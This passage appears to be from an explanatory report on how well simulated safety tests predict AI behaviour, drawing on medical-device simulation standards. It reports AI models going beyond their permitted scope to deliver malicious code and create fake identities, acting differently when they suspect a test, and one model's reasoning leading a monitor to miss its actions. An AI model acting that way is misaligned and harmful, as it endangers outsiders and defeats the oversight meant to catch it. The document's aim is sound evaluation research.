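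AISI searched the models' written reasoning to see how often this happened. Mythos 5 considered whether the results of its actions were simulated in only 9 per cent of the replays, so this probably does not explain its conduct. GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility so often that AISI left that model out of the main analysis. The exclusion was sensible, but it means the method works only on models that do not recognise the simulation. If later models do the same as GPT-6 Astra, AISI will have to exclude them too or build a better simulation.

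### One hundred scenarios, eight models

AISI ran a second study to test whether the July attack was a freak event. Researchers generated 100 simulated cyber challenges, each with a permitted target and notes on earlier failed attempts. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
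| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models made at least one attempt, so the behaviour is not limited to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic's models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 made none. Opus 5.5's usual stated reason was that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5's was that it would be too difficult. A more skilled model that gave the same reason as GPT-5.5 for holding back might well attack when the task was easier for it. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

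GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 per cent of its runs, its output included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models. Astra might be more careful on a network it believed to be real. AISI replies that the attacks went beyond Astra's instructions even within the simulated world.

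### Whether newer models improved or noticed the test

Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to realise that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2 per cent of runs, and recognised the purpose of the test 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. AISI therefore says it cannot confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the later improvement.

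The case for training rests partly on an experiment that Anthropic described in September. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a model developed from the same half-trained version but given more *alignment environments*. Some of these training tasks, for example, cannot be completed by legitimate means and reward the model for accepting failure. A grader scored both models on biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The released model averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8.

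Anthropic had tried a few such tasks while developing Mythos 5. It released a version without them, partly because its staff found that version much more usable, and it now considers this a mistake.

The experiment is good evidence that training matters, because the two versions had the same starting point. It does not fully answer AISI, since the extra training might also have made the model better at spotting this kind of test. The grader scored reasoning in simulated scenarios, and a model could have reasoned more carefully there because it suspected a test. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether the versions suspected a test equally often, and whether the difference between them remained in runs where neither did.

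Anthropic also built a simulated version of the incidents, in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Its results for the same models look quite different from AISI's.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

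Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Anthropic counted creating a fake identity as severely harmful, whereas AISI's figure covers only the final stage of an attack. Anthropic's auditor was also trying to provoke misconduct. Both studies found a much higher rate for Mythos 5 than for the other models, which supports the claim that it was worse than they were. Neither column supports a claim about how often a model would misbehave in deployment, and the two columns give very different impressions of how safe the newer models are.

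In Anthropic's version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they wrote that the environment was simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that they were correct and that its simulation may have been recognisable as one.

### Should misconduct in a simulation count?

AISI advises evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says it is in a simulation. One objection is that people do things in video games that they would never do in real life, and few people regard this as evidence of bad character. If a model correctly concludes that the people in a test aren't real, attacking them may show little about how it treats real people.

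The analogy is weaker than it looks because a player can reliably tell a game from real life, and the models in these incidents could not, or did not. Even if Mythos 5's belief had been sincere, it was a poor basis for attacking someone who might have been real. A simulated test can therefore measure recklessness, meaning a model's willingness to risk harming a real person, without measuring whether it would harm someone it knew to be real. Evaluators need to say which of the two they claim to have found.

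Evaluators who accept a model's claim that its victims aren't real may also overlook dangerous conduct. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews records for such conduct, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in its incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

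How well a simulated attack predicts behaviour in deployment depends on what leads the model to conclude that its surroundings are fake. If a hypothetical model attacks in 80 per cent of the runs where it reaches that conclusion and never otherwise, and it reaches it in 75 per cent of test runs, its measured attack rate is 60 per cent. In OpenAI's records of real coding work, models showed this belief only 0.76 per cent of the time. At that frequency, the hypothetical model's attack rate in deployment would be about 0.6 per cent, a hundred times lower.

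That calculation assumes the model makes the mistake at about the same rate in every kind of job. If it instead tends to make the mistake when honest methods have failed, the rate in those jobs could be close to the 60 per cent seen in the test. The average for ordinary work would hide this, because in most jobs the model has nothing to excuse. The evidence about Mythos 5 points towards the second possibility, so AISI's advice seems right for that model. There is less reason to apply the advice in full to GPT-6 Astra, which had good grounds for its belief and whose motives have not been investigated in the same way.

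The advice is also one-sided. AISI counts misconduct from a model that recognises a simulation, but doubts good conduct from a model that recognises an alignment test. This makes sense for finding faults, since a missed fault can be harmful, but it does not work for ranking models. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent may be too high because it treated the setting as unreal, and Opus 5.5's zero may be too low because it treated the setting as a test of its conduct. The gap between them could therefore be much smaller in real use.

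A test on the live internet would remove the doubt about simulation, but it would put strangers at risk without their consent. After the incident, AISI stopped giving agents internet access by default and began introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. AISI therefore had to run its follow-up studies in simulation, even though they examined an agent that had wrongly said it was in a simulation.

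## Community standards for accepting evidence from models

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own standard for how closely a simulation had to match real use. Companies that sell medical devices in the United States have a common procedure. If a manufacturer offers a computer simulation as evidence that a heart valve will not crack, the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can both consult published recommendations on when to trust the simulation.

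The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) extends V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued in 2018. The guidance applies to models based on physics or known mechanisms, such as a simulation of bending metal, but not to a machine-learning model on its own.

### From a question to a credible simulation

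The manufacturer starts with a *question of interest*, the decision or concern that the simulation will help settle. In an FDA webinar on the guidance, Pathmanathan (2024) advised manufacturers to ask about the real world, not the model. For example, "Will the device resist fatigue fracture under the worst load it is likely to meet?" is a better question than "Is the device safe?", which is too broad.

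The *context of use* sets out what the simulation will predict and how the manufacturer will use the prediction. It also lists any other evidence, such as bench tests or animal studies.

That list matters for the next step, assessing *model risk*. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain that this combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. A simulation that supplements a large clinical trial has little influence. If it replaces the trial, the same error is more likely to hurt someone.

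The manufacturer then sets *credibility goals*, which are stricter when the risk is higher. V&V 40 has 23 factors, according to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, and the manufacturer defines grades of rigour for each. For the number of physical samples, for example, the lowest grade is one sample, the next is several but too few for statistics, and the highest is a statistically meaningful number. The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit their plan for comment before collecting the evidence.

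*Verification* checks the software and the arithmetic. Engineers run the program on a problem with a known exact answer. They also divide the simulated object into smaller and smaller pieces to see whether the result stops changing.

*Validation* compares the simulation with measurements of something real. Viceconti and colleagues insist that "there is no validation in the absence of comparator data".

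*Applicability* is how relevant that comparison is to the context of use. Engineers might validate a model of a hip implant by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a bench, but use the model to predict what happens in patients with different anatomy, bone tissue and movement. The more the patients differ from the bench conditions, the less the validation supports the prediction. The engineers also have to consider whether what they measured is closely related to what they want to know.

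Finally, the manufacturer judges whether all the evidence is adequate for the context of use. This resembles Parker's adequacy for purpose, but V&V 40 adds a rule for how strict the standard should be. A favourable judgement covers only that context of use, and the manufacturer has to make a separate case for any other.

### A titanium plate for broken ribs

Surgeons repair some broken ribs with a titanium plate. Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, modelled a flat, eight-hole plate and assessed the model for two uses. A broken plate could injure the patient or require another operation, so they rated the consequence of a wrong decision as medium for both uses.

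| | Longer plates | Curved plates |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Do extra holes make the plate perform worse? | Can the model predict how curved plates bend? |
| Other evidence | None | Physical tests of curved plates |
| Influence of the model | High | Medium |
| Largest acceptable error | 5% | 10% |
| Result | Predicted change under 0.2% | Errors of up to 7% |

To validate the model, Park and Lee bent real eight-hole plates between rollers, a standard bench test. They prepared five plates, but one slipped, leaving four. The model's estimate of stiffness was about 2 per cent too high, and its estimate of the force needed to bend the plate by 10 millimetres was nearly 5 per cent too low. The errors for all five quantities they compared were within the 5 per cent limit.

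How much error is acceptable in a model depends on how the model will be used. For the curved plates, an error of 7 per cent was acceptable because the manufacturer would also have physical tests, but it would have been too large if the model had been the only evidence.

The evidence for the longer plates is weaker than the tiny predicted change suggests. The bench test keeps the rollers the same distance apart for every plate length, so the extra length has almost no effect on the result. Nobody bent a plate with 10 or 12 holes, and Park and Lee concede that a regulator would need such tests before relying on the simulation alone.

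They also chose the value for friction between plate and rollers that brought the model closest to the bench results they used for validation. Stiffness hardly depended on friction, but the force at 10 millimetres ranged from 9 per cent too low to 12 per cent too high across the values they tried. Part of the agreement therefore comes from calibration, as it did with the copper strips in the Bay model. The bench test is also a stand-in for a rib that moves with every breath, so a model can match the test perfectly without supporting the inference from the test to the rib.

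*Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* proposes comparing a simulation's error with the distance between its prediction and the point where harm begins, as an alternative to setting a fixed percentage. Suppose blood cells in a device rupture at a stress of 300 units and the simulation is accurate to within 20. If it predicts a stress of 100, the error hardly matters, but if it predicts 290, the real stress could be high enough to destroy cells. The paper acknowledges that deciding when a model is sufficiently validated is often subjective.

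Vehicle regulators set a similar condition for simulated driving. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers that use simulation to show that the tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also require a credibility assessment of simulation tools. A simulator that reproduces how cars cut in on a dry motorway would still need separate validation for pedestrians at night.

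### Guidance for AI evaluations

The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the first three steps of V&V 40 to AI models that supply evidence about drugs. In one example, an AI model's output is the only basis for deciding which participants in a drug trial can go home without 24-hour monitoring for a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the model risk is high. In another, an AI model checks how full the vials of a drug are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrongly filled vial is still serious, but the extra check reduces the model's influence and lowers the risk to medium.

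In these examples the AI model is the instrument, and the patients or vials are the target. In a safety test the AI system is the target, and the mock office or simulated coding job takes the place of the device maker's simulation. The guidance for such tests is newer and covers less of the inference.

On 30 January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released an initial public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to a comment from Princeton, the draft first has evaluators define their objective and select benchmarks that meet it. This resembles stating a question of interest, though the draft focuses on what models can do rather than how they tend to behave.

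A companion report from NIST, AI 800-3, uses statistical models to estimate accuracy beyond the particular questions in a benchmark, and applies the method to 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method helps generalise results to more questions of the same kind, but not to different material such as a law firm's files.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also published best practices for evaluations in July. The network states that "interpretation of results is also not in scope", and leaves red-teaming and the special problems of testing agents to other guidance. An evaluator could follow these practices and still have no method for inferring deployment behaviour from the results.

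The European Union goes further in one respect, by requiring developers who sign its code of practice to make evaluations similar to deployment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary but may shape expectations elsewhere. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories have to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match its "expected use context", which they might do by giving the model the tools and scaffold that customers will give it. The code's safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, and not to every system that other companies build with those models.

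*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes more explicit rules about scope for experiments that randomly give some people access to AI and compare their performance with that of people without it. For external validity, it requires each study to "specify its inferential scope explicitly". Researchers have to name the population, task, organisation and AI system to which their finding applies, and say what further evidence would extend it. A trial with experienced programmers and one version of a model would therefore not support a general claim that AI makes people more productive. The paper also recommends using the same model version throughout the study, since an update halfway through would change the treatment.

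*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) proposes an *evaluation contract* for claims based on data from deployed systems, using self-driving cars as its examples. Companies testing these cars in California reported each time the automated system disengaged, but those testing on easier roads could report fewer disengagements without having better cars. Federal crash reports omit the number of miles the cars drove. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars did include the mileage, but its comparison with human drivers still depends on matching the roads and conditions.

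Under the contract, evaluators state the claim before they look for data. They then specify the capability they are measuring, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how failures are recorded, and who controls the evidence. For external validity, they must define "the deployment distribution and the scope over which the evaluation claim applies." Lin and colleagues have proposed the contract but have not tried it on an actual evaluation.

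The principles and the contract would both prevent some careless claims, but neither settles how closely a test must match deployment. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes how similar scenarios must be for a valid comparison as "an open research question". V&V 40 has no universal answer either, but under it the required rigour depends on the risk, and the manufacturer is expected to check the simulation against something real.

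### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a specified unacceptable outcome in a given setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how developers could build one from test results. They divide the risk from scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals, into three parts:

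P(scheming causes the outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(outcome | will scheme)

As an invented example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 multiply to 0.001. Balesni and colleagues warn that any such numbers would very likely be unreliable at present, but the formula shows what a developer has to argue. The developer can show that the model cannot scheme, that it could not cause the outcome even if it tried, or that monitoring and other controls would stop it. Evidence that the model is well aligned can support the case by lowering the middle probability, but in 2024 Balesni and colleagues considered the science too immature for this to be the main argument.

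The first option has become harder to defend since then, because agents have tried to deceive real people and hidden what they were doing in tests. This makes controls more important. Red teams can test them by assuming that the model is hostile and trying to defeat the safeguards. This method doesn't require measuring how the model will choose to behave, but the red team must be as resourceful as the model. Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions in any of these arguments.

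A safety case can also state what happens if an assumption fails. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a similar "Validity Case" for AI that judges people. Suppose an employer uses a forecast of how long applicants will stay in a job as a measure of their diligence. The employer would have to support that interpretation separately from the forecast. If it could not, it might have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past rejections.

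### Will the agent leak customer data?

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to answer questions about orders, and the vendor says the agent will not leak customer data. The vendor has built a simulated help desk with invented customers and run 3,000 conversations in which someone asks for another customer's details. The steps of V&V 40 would apply as follows.

| Step | What the shop needs | Can present practice supply it? |
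|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Will the agent disclose a customer's details to someone else in more than 1 in 100,000 conversations over three months? | Yes |
| Context of use | Use the simulated help desk, with other listed evidence, to decide whether to connect the agent to customer records | Yes |
| Model risk | Ratings for the test's influence and for the harm from a leak | Yes, by judgement |
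| Credibility goals | Grades of rigour for realism, sample size and grading | Partly, as there are no agreed grades |
| Verification | Proof that the records were within reach and that the grader recognises leaks | Mostly |
| Validation | A comparison with the agent's behaviour towards real customers | Only for fairly common behaviour |
| Applicability | Reasons to think the comparison covers rare requests, skilled fraudsters and later versions | Very little |

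The risk depends partly on how the shop designs its software. A leaked address could help a stalker find someone, so the consequence is high. If the agent can open every customer's record, the test is the main reason to believe it will not leak them, so the test's influence is high too. But if the software shows the agent only the record of the customer who has logged in, the agent has much less to leak. As with the vials, an independent safeguard lowers the model risk without improving the test, and it may well cost less than a better test.

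Suppose the agent can open every record and the grader finds no leak in the 3,000 conversations. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the leak rate for requests of this kind. If one real conversation in 200 contains such a request, the bound for all conversations is 0.1 per cent divided by 200, or one in 200,000, which meets the shop's target.

That result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the grader misses half of all leaks, the bound doubles to one in 100,000, which only just meets the target. If such requests appear in one conversation in 50, the bound is one in 50,000 even with a perfect grader, and the agent misses the target. Repeating the calculation with a range of plausible values is a simple form of uncertainty quantification. The vendor can plant known leaks in some transcripts to measure the grader's accuracy, and the shop can count suspicious requests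 in its old correspondence.

To validate the simulation, the shop could let the agent draft replies to real customers for a month while staff approve each one. Leaks would probably be too rare to compare, but the agent might open records it had no reason to open often enough for a comparison. If the mix of requests were the same and the agent did this in 40 of every 10,000 simulated conversations and 45 of every 10,000 real ones, the shop would have some reason to trust the simulation. A real figure of 400 would show that the simulation was badly wrong. OpenAI's checks of its forecasts after release are the closest existing practice.

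Applicability is the weakest step. An agent that seldom opens the wrong record might still disclose one when a clever fraudster asks, and a month of ordinary customers may not include anyone like that. The agent might also behave better because it recognises that the help desk is simulated.

Choong and colleagues collected uses of AI from experts in financial services, including support for call-centre staff, and expanded them into 107 detailed scenarios using a language model and repeated human review. The shop could do the same with its own staff, which would make it less likely to overlook a common kind of request. It would still need evidence that the agent behaves the same way in a scenario as it does with a real customer.

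The evidence would support a claim about how this version of the agent handles the kinds of request in the test, but not the vendor's original claim that the agent will not leak customer data.

### Immature methods, changing models and private data

Critics worry that early standards will entrench immature methods. A rule that models must pass the blackmail test, for example, would have rewarded developers for training on near-copies of the test. This is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into law. It has less force against V&V 40, which leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer. Pathmanathan describes the FDA's version as "not prescriptive". The EU code similarly refers to "at least the state of the art", so developers are expected to change their methods as better ones appear. Ship testers made a similar compromise when they adopted an interim friction line.

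The drawback of flexibility is that a company can choose goals it expects to meet. Park and Lee used professional judgement to set their grades, and gave low ones to the number of samples and test conditions because they had so little physical evidence. A reviewer can object to such choices more effectively before the results are in, so AI developers have good reason to submit their plans early too.

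Models also change faster than anyone can validate them. The committee behind V&V 40 formed in 2010, the standard appeared eight years later, and the FDA's final guidance took another five. An AI vendor may replace its model several times in a year. The FDA's draft guidance on AI addresses part of this problem by calling for maintenance throughout a model's life, since performance can change when new data differ from the training data.

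For AI evaluations, the shop could make its licence expire whenever the vendor changes the model, the tools or the instructions, and repeat the cheaper checks before renewing it. Evaluators could also validate a test procedure across several generations of models, much as a towing tank builds a record across ships. This would save time as long as new models respond to the procedure in the same way as earlier ones, but a model that is better at recognising tests could respond differently without warning. If validation cannot keep up, the shop can restrict which records a new version may open until more evidence is available.

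Developers hold much of the deployment data, and Lin and colleagues point out that the people with the best access to the evidence are often the least independent. For example, Waymo's mileage records made a useful safety study possible, but Waymo had an interest in the result. Excluding the company would have made the study worse. Lin and colleagues instead recommend publishing the definitions and methods, giving outsiders controlled access to the data, and having independent researchers repeat the analysis where they can.

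The EU code requires developers to use independent external evaluators, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article. But a developer can claim an exemption if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption rests partly on comparable benchmark performance, which is weak evidence of similar safety because models with similar scores can behave quite differently in use.

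The shop is better placed than most outside evaluators because it has its own customers' conversations and can run the pilot itself. It would still need the vendor to disclose changes to the model and, ideally, to let an auditor read the agent's reasoning. The FDA can refuse to approve a device if the manufacturer does not supply adequate evidence, and a large enough customer can similarly make disclosure a condition of buying the agent.
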